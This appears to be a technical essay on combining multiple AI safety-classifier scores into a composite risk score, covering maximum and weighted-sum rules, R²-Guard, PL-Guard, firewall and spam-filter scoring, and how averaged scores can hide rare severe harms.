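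The rule allows A and flags B and C. It doesn't rank B and C, but a deployer who needs a ranking can divide each score by its threshold and rank requests by their highest ratio. The highest ratios are about 0.8 for A, 50 for B and 3 for C, which gives the same order as expected harm.

The flag-if-any rule does not use scores below the thresholds. A request that scores 0.009 in each of ten categories as severe as weapons help would pass, although it has about a 9% chance of belonging to at least one of them if the categories are independent.

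False alarms also accumulate. If 13 classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag about 12% of harmless requests. With 29 classifiers, the figure is about 25%. It would stay at 1% only if all the classifiers made their errors on the same requests.

### The worst severity and the number of categories

Another approach is to detect which harms are present and use the severity of the worst one as the risk score. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, used this rule to grade language models' answers to 200 patient questions. Three other language models checked each answer for six kinds of risky wording, including treatment instructions, doses and overconfident claims, and rated the severity of each kind from 0 to 5. For example, "Stop your insulin" is rated 5, and a suggestion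 to try a saline rinse 1. The answer's overall risk is the highest of these ratings, with a separate count of the kinds present.

Doshi doesn't add the severities because the levels only rank harms. That is a good reason to use the maximum, but Doshi then averages the three judges' ratings, which assumes that the levels are evenly spaced.

The average risk scores of the six models tested differed by less than 0.2, with overlapping margins of error, but their scores in individual categories did differ. Two models with extra training on medical text scored lower than their general-purpose counterparts for mentions of high-risk drugs but higher for overconfident claims.

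Taking the maximum also makes the overall score sensitive to errors in the least reliable categories. The judges agreed fairly well on four of the six categories, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.19 and 0.31 for the other two. If the judges overrate an answer in one of these two, the overall risk can rise to that level even if the other five ratings are low.

For requests A and B, the rule in effect combines the severity of the worst likely harm with a count of labels. At the same cutoff of 0.25, A has three labels and B has one. If the count only breaks ties, B still ranks above A.

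### R²-Guard: logical links between categories

Categories are often linked. Instructions for self-harm are a kind of self-harm content, so a high score for the instructions and a low one for self-harm contradict each other. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, describe a guard model that uses such links to estimate the probability that a text is unsafe:

1. Existing classifiers give a probability for each category and one for "unsafe" in general.
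2. People write logical rules. Some link a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". Others link two categories, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm". Each rule has a weight, w.
3. The system lists every combination of true and false labels. The value of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its labels, multiplied by e^w for each rule that it obeys.
4. The probability of "unsafe" is the total value of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total value of all combinations.

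Suppose a request scores 0.50 for weapons help and 0.40 for "unsafe", and the only rule, with a weight of 2, is that weapons help implies unsafe. Any combination of the two labels that satisfies the rule has its value multiplied by e², or about 7.39.

| Weapons help | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Obeys the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | Yes | 2.22 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | Yes | 1.48 |
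| Yes | No | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | No | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | Yes | 1.48 |

The two combinations with "unsafe" have a total value of 2.96 out of 5.48, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.54. If all weights are positive, this probability can't be lower than the original "unsafe" score, because the rules about "unsafe" penalise only combinations in which it is false. In Kang and Li's example, the probability rises from 0.48 to 0.63.

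A rule linking two categories changes both scores. For example, if the self-harm instructions category scores 0.60 and the self-harm category scores 0.20, a rule with a weight of 2 changes the scores to 0.32 and 0.34, respectively.

The logic still doesn't account for how severe each harm is. If A and B both have an "unsafe" score of 0.50, and each of the four labels implies "unsafe" with the same weight of 2, the results are 0.88 for A and 0.68 for B.

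Each extra label doubles the number of combinations, so 14 labels produce 16,384. Kang and Li's faster version groups related categories and works through one group at a time. It took 6% of the reasoning time and was just as accurate on average.

The most informative test compared R²-Guard with taking the highest score from the same underlying classifiers. Over six datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 86.9 for R²-Guard and 81.6 for the highest score. Kang and Li built one of the six datasets, but R²-Guard also had the higher average on the other five, at 89.2 compared with 84.9.

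R²-Guard's rule weights can be fitted to simulated data. Kang and Li generated random category scores, labelled an example "unsafe" if its highest score was above 0.5, and fitted the weights to these labels. Although the labels depend only on the maximum score, this worked about as well as fitting to real examples on the two datasets where they could compare. R²-Guard's advantage over the maximum may therefore come more from adding up several moderately high scores, or from the general "unsafe" score, than from well-chosen weights.

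R²-Guard also detected 98.7% of unsafe prompts that had been through jailbreak attacks, compared with 74.7% for the maximum. This is weaker evidence, because the test had no safe prompts and used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a system that gave every prompt a higher score would also have done well. All of these results are now mainly of historical interest, since the classifiers date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones may gain less from the added logic.

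### Later work on rules and reasoning

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines probabilities with logical rules, but acts on the most probable rule instead of the total. A language model estimates the probability of facts about a prompt and its answer, for example that the request is harmful or that the main model refused it. A logic program then calculates the probability that each rule applies. If the most probable rule for harmful help has a probability above 0.5, the main model refuses or rewrites its answer. If not, the system checks for wrongful refusals in the same way.

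Chatterji and colleagues chose the strongest rule because a detailed policy has many rules, and many low probabilities can combine into a high one. If 20 rules each have a 5% chance of applying and are treated as independent, the chance that at least one applies is 64%. That figure is correct if the rules really are independent and the probabilities are calibrated, but small errors shared by all 20 could also produce it.

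They tested the system on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. They used the same main model throughout and another language model to grade the answers.

| System | Unsafe prompts given harmful help | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

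PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but refused 23 more safe prompts. Using 16 facts instead of 4 reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, a difference of only three prompts. These comparisons don't show how much acting on the strongest rule helped, because neither isolates its effect.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, rather than logical rules applied to scores. Guards trained with the written reasoning were no more accurate than guards trained on the same data without it. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, in which case logical rules might not improve results on them either.

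### Adding points in web firewalls

The Core Rule Set, published by the security foundation OWASP, adds up points for signs of different attacks. A critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. One critical match is enough to reach the default threshold of 5, but less severe matches reach it only in combination, such as a warning and a notice.

A deployer could adapt this to language models by counting a score of at least 0.25 as a match and classing toxicity as a notice, jailbreaking as a warning, misuse as an error and weapons help as critical. Request A then gets 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points and request B gets 5, so the system blocks both. If the deployer raises the threshold to 7 to reduce false alarms, the system still blocks A but lets B through. The points reflect severity, but their range is so narrow that three notices outweigh one critical match.

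CRS warns that raising the threshold lets many attacks through. It criticises Cloudflare, which runs firewalls for other companies' websites, for setting its default far too high. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 (the default) and 60. If each critical match adds the usual 5 points, a request needs eight critical matches to reach 40. High thresholds reduce false alarms, though Cloudflare notes that ordinary file uploads may trigger the rule even at 25.

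The total also doesn't show where the points came from. Operators can set a "paranoia level" from 1 to 4, with higher levels adding stricter rules that cause more false alarms. According to OWASP CRS (2026), a total of 15 in version 3 could come from three rules at level 1 or one at level 2, and the log entry for the block didn't show which. Version 4 assigns the same points but keeps a subtotal for each level. By default, it also logs every request that scores above zero, so operators can see requests that came close to being blocked.

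### Adding evidence in SpamAssassin

SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, also adds up the scores of every rule that matches. SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes a spam message that matched six rules, worth 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.32, 0.65 and 0.001 points. The total of about 1.3 was far below that mail server's threshold of 9, so the filter let the message through. The default threshold is 5, which SpamAssassin's manual calls "quite aggressive". The manual suggests 8 or 10 for internet providers and advises against deleting any message that scores below 15.

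In SpamAssassin's file of default scores, the highest score in the main automatically fitted set is 4.4, so no rule in that set can reach the default threshold alone, but many weak rules together can easily exceed it. A user commenting on SpamAssassin's *Bug 6629* had received a message that scored 69.3 points from 71 rules, none worth more than 3.2.

Scores can also be negative. A sender with a certain commercial certification gets −5 points, which cancels 5 points of evidence for spam. The total is therefore a *compensatory rule*, in which low values on some signals offset a high value on another. The mean is also compensatory. Compensation is reasonable in a spam filter, because a trustworthy sender is evidence that a message isn't spam. It is much riskier when the signals measure separate harms. If a deployer gave verified business customers −5 points, those points could cancel a critical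 match for weapons help.

SpamAssassin's total has a clearer meaning than a firewall's because all its rules are evidence about a single question, whether the message is spam. Since version 3.0.0, SpamAssassin has fitted the scores with a perceptron, a simple neural network that learns a weight for each rule and converts the sum of the matching rules' weights to a value between 0 and 1. The total therefore behaves much like log-odds on a different scale. The target is about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at a threshold of 5.

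Fitting all the scores together also accounts for overlap between rules. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that a message its word-based filter rates as 99% likely to be spam can get fewer points for that rating than one rated 80%, because the higher-rated message will probably match other rules too. A deployer could fit scores for jailbreaking, toxicity, misuse and weapons help in the same way, but would first have to choose one event to predict. If that event were "breaks any rule", an insult and a request for a weapon would again count as the same outcome.

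## What weights mean and how they are chosen

Many composite scores multiply each signal by a number, its *weight*, and add the results. The weights in such a sum determine how much of one signal offsets a given amount of another, although they may look like general measures of each signal's importance.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a deployer thinks that weapons help matters most and toxicity least, and chooses this formula:

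composite = 0.2 × jailbreak + 0.1 × toxicity + 0.2 × misuse + 0.5 × weapons help

Request A scores 0.25 and request B scores 0.29, so B ranks slightly higher. Weapons help has five times the weight of toxicity, so 0.10 on the weapons signal counts as much as 0.50 on the toxicity signal. The weights therefore give a message that is certain to be an insult the same score as one with a 20% chance of asking for help with a weapon, which few deployers would accept if asked directly.

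Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is always a rate of exchange between the two scores. If the weapons score falls by one unit and the toxicity score rises by s units, the total changes by s × (toxicity weight) − (weapons weight), so it stays the same when s equals the weapons weight divided by the toxicity weight. This rate is the same whatever the two scores are.

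They argue that such a weight can't express importance as people usually mean it, because an exchange rate depends on the units of measurement and importance doesn't. In their example, a sustainability index lets €100 million of national income make up for a fall of one percentage point in protected species. If the index switches to income per person, the equivalent might be €100, so the ratio of the weights has to change from 100 million to 100, even though people consider wildlife as important as before. Converting the variables to a common range doesn't solve this, because the conversion depends on the highest values in the data.

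If the highest weapons-help score in the logs is 0.50, a developer might divide all weapons-help scores by 0.50 so that they run from 0 to 1. The weights in the configuration file are still 0.5 for weapons help and 0.1 for toxicity, but an increase in the original weapons-help score now adds 10 times as much to the combined score as an equal increase in the toxicity score, up from 5 times.

Weighted sums can still work when every signal is a calibrated probability. The scale is then fixed, and the ratio of two weights is the ratio of two severities, as an expected-harm score requires. It is a mistake to set these weights by asking people how important each signal is. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a common way of doing this, in which experts divide 100 tokens among the variables. If three harm categories each get at least one token, the largest possible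 ratio between two weights is 98 to 1, so the tokens can't represent severities of 1,000, 10 and 1.

Munda and Nardo recommend asking about trade-offs instead. An expert compares two requests that differ only in toxicity and weapons help, and adjusts one score until the requests seem equally bad. If a request that is certain to be an insult seems as bad as one with a 0.2% chance of seeking weapons help, the weight on weapons help should be 500 times the weight on toxicity. Three harm categories need two such comparisons. The method is harder than rating importance, and few people can intuitively judge a probability of 0.2%. It may be easier to ask experts how many insults they would let through to stop one request for weapons help.

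For weights that are meant to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend a voting rule that compares requests in pairs. Each signal's votes go to the request with the higher score on that signal, and its weight is its number of votes. A beats B on three of the four signals, so B can rank first only if weapons help has more than half the votes. But then a request with a weapons score of 0.001 would beat one that scores 0 for weapons and 0.99 for misuse, although their expected harms are 1 and 9.9. The rule ignores the size of the difference between scores, so it is a poor fit for probabilities that range from 0.001 to 0.99.

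### Stated weight and actual influence

A signal's influence on the composite depends on its weight, its spread, and its correlation with other signals. Suppose a composite combines only two signals, toxicity and weapons, which are uncorrelated. Toxicity scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, while weapons scores are nearly always close to zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01. Each signal's contribution to the composite's variance is its weight times its standard deviation, squared.

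| Toxicity weight | Weapons weight | Share of variance from weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 9 | 17% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.96% |

With equal weights, the composite is practically a toxicity score. Toxicity still has most of the influence even when the weapons weight is nine times as high.

Correlation between signals can also make a signal's weight look more important than it is. If the two signals have a correlation of 0.3 and equal weights, the squared correlation between the composite and the weapons signal is about 12%, and nearly all of that comes from toxicity. If the weapons signal had a weight of zero, the figure would still be 9%, so an analyst looking at the logs could conclude that the signal matters when it has no effect on any decision.

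Paruolo and colleagues illustrate both effects with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, the squared correlation with the total is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. Influence can also be unequal when all three have the same variance. If teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. Jailbreak and misuse signals could reduce the influence of toxicity in the same way, since people who disguise a request often intend to misuse the answer.

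The team then examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. The stated weights rarely matched the actual influence. In most cases, correlations in the data meant that no set of positive weights could produce the influence the developers said they wanted.

A deployer shouldn't try to give signals equal influence across all traffic. A weapons signal should add little to the score of an ordinary request but dominate the score when it is high. A better check of its influence is to count how many requests would drop out of the review queue if the signal were set to zero.

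Rescaling signals before adding them also implicitly changes their weights. In the example with two signals, converting both to standard scores raises the relative weight of weapons help by a factor of 20. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who compare countries, warns that rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 can increase the effect of those with a narrow range, and that outliers can distort the result.

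### A conversational score with one dominant signal

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, present a composite score for whole conversations, in which a user might obtain dangerous instructions in harmless-looking pieces. It is a weighted sum of three signals:

- drift away from the opening topic, with a default weight of 0.35
- the build-up of sensitive information about people and organisations, with a weight of 0.45
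- a decline in how often the main model refuses, with a weight of 0.20

The team first simulated signal values for three conversations of 30 turns each. One was harmless, one extracted information in fragments and one gradually wore down the model's refusals. The information signal dominated the composite. The fragmented conversation reached 0.51, above the warning threshold of 0.45, but the one that wore down refusals never got past 0.17. With a weight of 0.20, the refusal signal can add at most 0.20 to the total, so it could never trigger this warning alone. (The system also has a separate warning threshold for each signal.)

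Mishra and colleagues attribute the information signal's dominance to its weight. But a weight of 0.45 is not much higher than one of 0.35, and the other two signals stayed low in the fragmented conversation, so differences in how much the signals varied probably mattered too. Because they constructed the signal values by hand, the simulation shows how the formula behaves but doesn't show what real conversations look like.

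They also tested the formula on a benchmark of 2,000 generated conversations with five types of attack. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). The default weights scored 0.523, and the best weights found in a search scored 0.784. Those weights were 0 for drift, 0.05 for information and 0.95 for refusals, although the paper says that the search kept every weight at 0.05 or more. The search gave nearly all the weight to refusals, which had the lowest default weight, and almost none to the signal that had dominated the simulation.

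### Where weights come from

No weighting method suits every composite score, and stakeholders may disagree about which to use (Kovacic, *Step 5*, European Commission training slides). The main methods for weighting safety signals need different data and fail in different ways.

| Source of weights | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | None, but experts must know the scales | Experts state importance instead of exchange rates |
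| Regression | Labelled requests with one outcome | Unstable weights when harmful examples are few |
| Severity estimates | Calibrated probabilities and severity ratios | Errors in either one distort the total |
| Weights that vary by request | Labelled requests similar to real traffic | Poor results on new kinds of content |

Experts tend to be better at choosing signals than at combining them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease in which doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' feature ratings did.

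*Regression* finds the weights that best predict a known outcome in past cases. It accounts for overlap between signals, and lenders use it to set the points on credit scorecards. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 past cases per signal before it beats equal weights on new cases. For a rare harm, it is safer to count only harmful cases toward that minimum, so four signals would need 60 to 80 harmful cases.

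With too little data, regression can give a signal a negative weight when its true weight is positive, so a higher weapons score, for example, could lower the combined risk score. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, simulated 100 samples of 25 cases each, using four predictors with positive true weights. Of the 400 estimated weights, 47 were negative. With 200 cases per sample, only three were negative.

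Some statistical methods choose weights without labels. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the combination of signals that varies most across requests. The OECD notes that this method gives little weight to variables that don't move with the others. That is a serious flaw for a safety score, because a deployer needs to notice when a weapons signal rises while all the others are low.

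More flexible models can learn combinations that no fixed weights could express, but they may also learn the quirks of their training data. Mishra and colleagues trained a small neural network on their three signals and a few other features, such as answer length. On the first version of their benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.598 for the default weights. The AUROC fell to 0.829 when they paraphrased the conversations and retrained the network. They also trained it on two types of attack and tested it on a third. Its AUROC was 1.000 on conversations that wore down refusals, 0.447 on fragmented requests and 0.000 on the gathering of personal details, where it ranked every harmful conversation below every harmless one.

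*AID* (Adaptive Integration of Detectors; Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary by request. A model reads each text and chooses weights that add up to 1. AID combines eight detectors built from labelled Wikipedia comments and tweets, and its weighting model was trained on another 2,000 sentences. On a mixture of toxic and offensive text, AID had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.71 for equal weights and 0.77 for the best single detector. Training the weighting model on only 200 sentences still gave 0.89.

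AID's advantage over equal weights almost disappeared with better detectors. When Wang and colleagues combined three publicly available ones, AID scored 0.93 on hate speech and 0.96 on offensive language, while equal weights scored 0.92 and 0.95. Part of AID's large gain with the eight weaker detectors may have come from its weighting model learning to recognise harmful text, since that model reads the text and trains on the labels. The main tests don't include an ordinary classifier trained on the same sentences, which would have helped show whether this happened.

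Varying weights also give a deployer no fixed trade-off between detectors' scores to inspect. Because the weights depend on the text, an attacker might be able to word a request so that the most relevant detector gets little weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested AID against attacks.

### The case for equal weights

Equal weights need no labelled data and can work surprisingly well. Dawes compared equal weights with human judges, randomly chosen positive weights and regression. The figures below are correlations between predictions and true outcomes.

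| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The first dataset has 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each. Both rows on grades use the same 90 graduate students with 10 variables each, so they count as one dataset for comparing weights. The faculty ratings cover 111 graduate students with three variables. In the last dataset, experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and greyness.

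Equal weights beat the judges in every comparison, and beat regression on the two smaller sets of students. Regression did clearly better on the psychiatric data, the only dataset with many cases per variable (78). The results therefore support equal weights mainly when data are scarce.

Dawes attributes the results to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though the ratio of X's weight to Y's differs by a factor of four. When Anthropic combined a probe and a classifier for the same harm, equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones, which fits this pattern.

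### Evidence against equal weights

Newman argued that supporters of equal weights had overstated their case. He simulated data from populations with known true weights, fitted each model on one sample and tested it on the next. He also tested *ridge regression*, which shrinks the weights towards zero to make them more stable. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| True weights | Cases | Equal weights | Regression | Ridge regression |
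|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05, 0.62, 0.48 | 25 | 0.303 | 0.230 | 0.227 |
| 0.10, 0.37, 0.30, 0.16 | 25 | 0.532 | 0.560 | 0.546 |
| 0.10, 0.37, 0.30, 0.16 | 200 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.50, 0.50, −0.50 | 25 | 0.858 | 0.642 | 0.596 |

Equal weights had the lowest error only when the true weights were all positive and the sample was small. With 200 cases, the three methods had nearly the same error. Equal weights did much worse when one signal was useless or had a negative true weight.

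A negative weight can be correct even for a signal that doesn't predict harm by itself. Suppose a weapons classifier responds to both dangerous intent and chemistry vocabulary. A second classifier that detects only chemistry vocabulary wouldn't predict harm by itself, but subtracting some of its score from the first classifier's score would remove false alarms. The last row of the table shows a simulation of this situation, with some noise added to the outcome.

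Noise can reverse the result. In another simulation with 25 cases, regression beat equal weights in 89% of trials without added noise but in only 16% with the most noise. With 100 cases, regression beat equal weights in 84% of trials even with the most noise. Safety labels are often noisy because reviewers disagree, so a deployer with a few dozen labelled cases has good reason to start with equal weights or ridge regression.

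### When equal weights make sense

Dawes's and Newman's results are compatible once their conditions are clear. Equal weights are a reasonable choice when a higher value on every signal indicates higher risk, the signals have comparable scales, and they all predict the same outcome.

Signals point the same way when a higher score always indicates more risk, whatever the other signals show. The drift signal in the conversational study does not meet this condition. Drift alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on fragmented requests and 1.00 on conversations that wore down refusals, but 0.00 on those that gathered personal details. No fixed weight for drift therefore suits all three attacks. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, removing drift raised the composite's AUROC on the last group from 0.16 to 0.68, while removing the information signal lowered it to 0.00. This suggests that drift caused the composite's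 poor result on that group, although they attribute it to the information signal because the harmless conversations mentioned famous people such as Marie Curie.

Comparable scales matter just as much. Dawes calls equal weighting without standardised variables "nonsensical". Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.92 when they averaged two detectors of the same design, but between 0.62 and 0.71 when they averaged detectors whose designs gave scores on different scales.

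The flat maximum concerns how accurately a composite predicts a single outcome, such as a student's grades. Toxicity and help with weapons don't share an outcome, and how many insults are as bad as one chemical attack can't be determined from data on how often each occurs. The composites also aren't interchangeable. With the standard deviations used earlier, the sum with equal weights and the sum with weights of 1 and 1,000 have a correlation of only 0.07.

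Defining the outcome as "any violation" makes regression possible but hides failures on rare kinds of violation. If 100,000 requests included 7,000 toxic ones and 100 others that asked for help with weapons, a score that missed every weapons request could still catch 98.6% of violations. Giving the weapons signal much weight would do little to improve the regression's fit.

Dawes does describe a case where equal weights worked for combining different outcomes. Officials in Denver couldn't agree on how to weigh a police bullet's power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders, so researchers weighted all three equally. The chosen bullet was better than the existing one on all three, so any positive weights would have favoured it. The ranking of requests A and B does depend on the weights, because each scores higher than the other on at least one measure.

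A deployer can avoid the problem by using regression or equal weights only to combine the evidence for one harm, and weighting each harm by its severity when adding up the separate harms.

### Testing whether the weights matter

Precise weights are worth arguing about only if changing them would change what happens to requests. A deployer can test this on a sample of logged requests:

1. Choose a plausible range for each weight.
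2. Recalculate the scores with weights from across those ranges.
3. Count the decisions that change, separately for each harm category.

Suppose a service reviews every request with an expected harm of at least 10. It fixes the severity of toxicity at 1 but considers severities from 3 to 30 plausible for misuse and from 100 to 10,000 plausible for weapons help.

| Request | Lowest weights | Original weights | Highest weights | Decision |
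|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 3.7 | 9.7 | Always allow |
| B | 50.3 | 501 | 5,003 | Always review |
| C | 3 | 30 | 300 | Depends on the weights |

Two calculations per request are enough here to show whether the choice of weights can change the decision. Because no signal is negative, the lowest weights give the lowest possible score and the highest weights give the highest. If both scores are on the same side of the threshold, every combination in between gives the same decision. The decision for C changes when the severity of weapons help passes 333, so the deployer can focus on whether the true severity is above or below 333.

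The ranges have to reflect real uncertainty. Mishra and colleagues recommend varying the values for different kinds of disclosure in their information signal by 50% in either direction. For weapons help, that would mean severities from 500 to 1,500, and C would appear to be a clear case for review. The ranges should also allow for calibration errors. Paruolo and colleagues describe broader tests that also vary the scaling, the combination rule and the set of signals.

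If the service can review only a fixed number of requests, the deployer should compare the review queues that different weights produce, instead of counting changed decisions across all traffic. For example, if reviewers read the 200 highest-scoring requests out of 100,000 and new weights replace all 200, the entire queue changes but only 400 decisions do (200 requests added and 200 removed), or 0.4% of the total.

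## How a single score can hide rare severe events

A composite score can look accurate across all traffic while failing on the few requests that could do the most harm. Engineers who measure pollution have studied the same problem and named the main ways an index can mislead. For example, a river can look clean on most measurements and be badly polluted on one.

### Eclipsing, ambiguity and rigidity

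Swamee and Tyagi (2007), in *Improved Method for Aggregation of Water Quality Subindices*, describe three faults in rules that combine several measurements into one index:

- *Eclipsing*: the index fails to reflect poor quality in one or more of the measurements.
- *Ambiguity*: the index is unacceptable although every measurement is acceptable.
- *Rigidity*: adding measurements lowers the index artificially, so it no longer reflects the true quality.

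In water quality indices, a low value usually means dirty water, so rigidity leads to false alarms. In a risk score, a low value means safety, so the same fault hides danger, as when six extra classifiers lowered request B's mean. (Mogane, Masebe and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive review of water quality indices for lotic and lentic ecosystems*, use "rigidity" for a different fault, a fixed list of measurements that users can't change.)

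Rafizul, Sakib and Alamgir (2017), in *Appropriate Aggregation Function for Estimating of Pollution Index of a Selected River*, compared 18 rules for combining pollution scores, using data from a river in Bangladesh. They scored 16 measurements from 0 (clean) to 100 (severe pollution). At one station, cloudiness scored 95 and no other measurement scored above 44.

| Rule | Index at this station |
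|---|---|
| Mean | 24.3 |
| Weighted mean | 27.3 |
| Maximum | 95.0 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 129.9 |

The two means hide the high cloudiness score. The last rule overstates the overall severity, giving a result above the scale's maximum of 100. Even without the cloudiness score, it would give 88.6 for the other 15 measurements, none of which is above 44.

Rafizul and colleagues still chose the weighted mean. They rejected the maximum because it hardly changed when they varied the scores for chromium and sulphate from 5 to 100. The weighted mean is sensible for tracking gradual changes in a river, but a safety score used to decide whether to block a request has to reflect a single high classifier score, such as 95.

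### The masking proposition

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that no choice of weights fully protects a weighted average from eclipsing. Whatever the weights, there are two options where one has the higher average but the lower score on a critical measure, even though higher scores are better. The proposition concerns systems that read financial documents, but it applies to any weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 in which the weights are positive and add up to 1.

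Let w be the weight of the critical score. The proof constructs the two options:

1. Give X a critical score of 0 and a score of 1 on everything else. Its average is 1 − w.
2. Give Y the same score, b, on everything. Its average is b.
3. Choose any b between 0 and 1 − w. Such a b exists because the other weights are positive, so w is less than 1.
4. X now has the higher average, although its critical score is 0 and Y's is b.

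To apply this to requests, we can define each safety score as one minus the risk score and use the earlier weights of 0.2 for jailbreaking, 0.1 for toxicity, 0.2 for misuse and 0.5 for weapons help. A request that is certain to seek weapons help but has no other risk gets an average safety of 0.50. A request with a risk of 0.60 on all four signals gets 0.40. The first request therefore looks safer, even though weapons help has half of the total weight.

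The size of the possible error depends on the weights. The other signals can offset a difference in the weapons score of up to their total weight divided by the weapons weight. With the weights above, that limit is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so they can offset any difference. If the weights are instead severities of 1 for toxicity, 10 for misuse and 1,000 for weapons help, the limit is (1 + 10)/1,000 = 0.011.

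Offsetting of that size may be correct. A request that is certain to be both an insult and ordinary misuse has an expected harm of 11, slightly more than the 10 from a 1% chance of weapons help. Offsetting is a mistake if the weights misstate the severities, or if the deployer wants a limit on weapons risk that applies regardless of the other signals.

A strict enough pass mark can also prevent passed checks from offsetting a failed one. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows that, in a weighted sum of pass-or-fail checks, the other checks can offset a failed one only if their combined weight reaches the pass mark. With three checks worth one point each and a pass mark of 2.5, failing any one check means failing overall, because the other two add up to at most two points.

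### Offsetting within a request

Masking has three causes, and each needs a different remedy. The first is the formula that combines the scores. If a request scores 0.95 for weapons help and 0 in 12 other categories, its mean is 0.07, the same as for a request that scores 0.07 in all 13. Better classifiers wouldn't help, because the weapons classifier already gave the request a high score.

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries. Most methods gave similar rankings, and the differences mainly affected countries with unbalanced profiles, which do well on some measures and badly on others. A polite, plainly worded request for a weapon has a very unbalanced profile. A deployer who tests two rules on ordinary traffic could therefore find that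 they nearly always agree, and wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

### Weights fitted to common harms

A formula that can give weapons help enough weight may still give it too little if a regression on "any violation" sets the weights, because weapons requests are rare. Suppose the data contain 990 toxic requests and 10 that seek weapons help. One set of weights catches eight more weapons requests than another but misses ten more toxic ones. A developer who counts violations would reject the first set because it catches two fewer in total. But if each weapons request counts as 1,000 units of harm and each toxic request as 1, the first set prevents 7,990 more units of harm.

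Weighting each training example by its severity corrects what the score is trained to predict, but there are still too few severe examples. The fitted weights would depend heavily on ten requests, and one wrong label among them would have as much effect as 1,000 wrong toxicity labels.

The same problem can arise inside a classifier that covers several categories. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that returns 14 category scores. The labels for a harmful example listed the categories it violated but didn't establish whether it belonged to the others. If training had treated every unlisted category as a "no", the rare categories would have received a very large number of negative examples, some of them mislabeled. The team instead gave each harmful example at most one explicit "no", in an unrelated category, and never gave a category more of these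 than it had positive examples. Safe examples still counted as a "no" in all 14 categories, so this reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

### Evaluation on pooled data

Testing on pooled data can hide a failure even when the score itself doesn't. Suppose a test set contains 990 toxic requests and 10 weapons requests, and a system catches 95% of the toxic requests but none of the weapons requests. Its recall on the pooled data is about 94%. Catching all ten weapons requests would raise that to about 95%, and few people would investigate a difference of one percentage point.

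Ovalle and colleagues set a single threshold on the highest of the 14 scores so that the model flagged at most 5% of safe requests. The model caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall, but this pooled figure hides differences between categories. The model caught 87.5% of harmful requests about fraud, 81.5% of those about biological weapons and only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

Chemical weapons requests make up about 11% of the harmful requests in this test, far more than most services would see. If they made up 1%, and recall in every category stayed the same, pooled recall would rise to 80.4%. A model that missed every chemical weapons request but matched the real model in the other categories would then score 79.8%, higher than the real model's published result.

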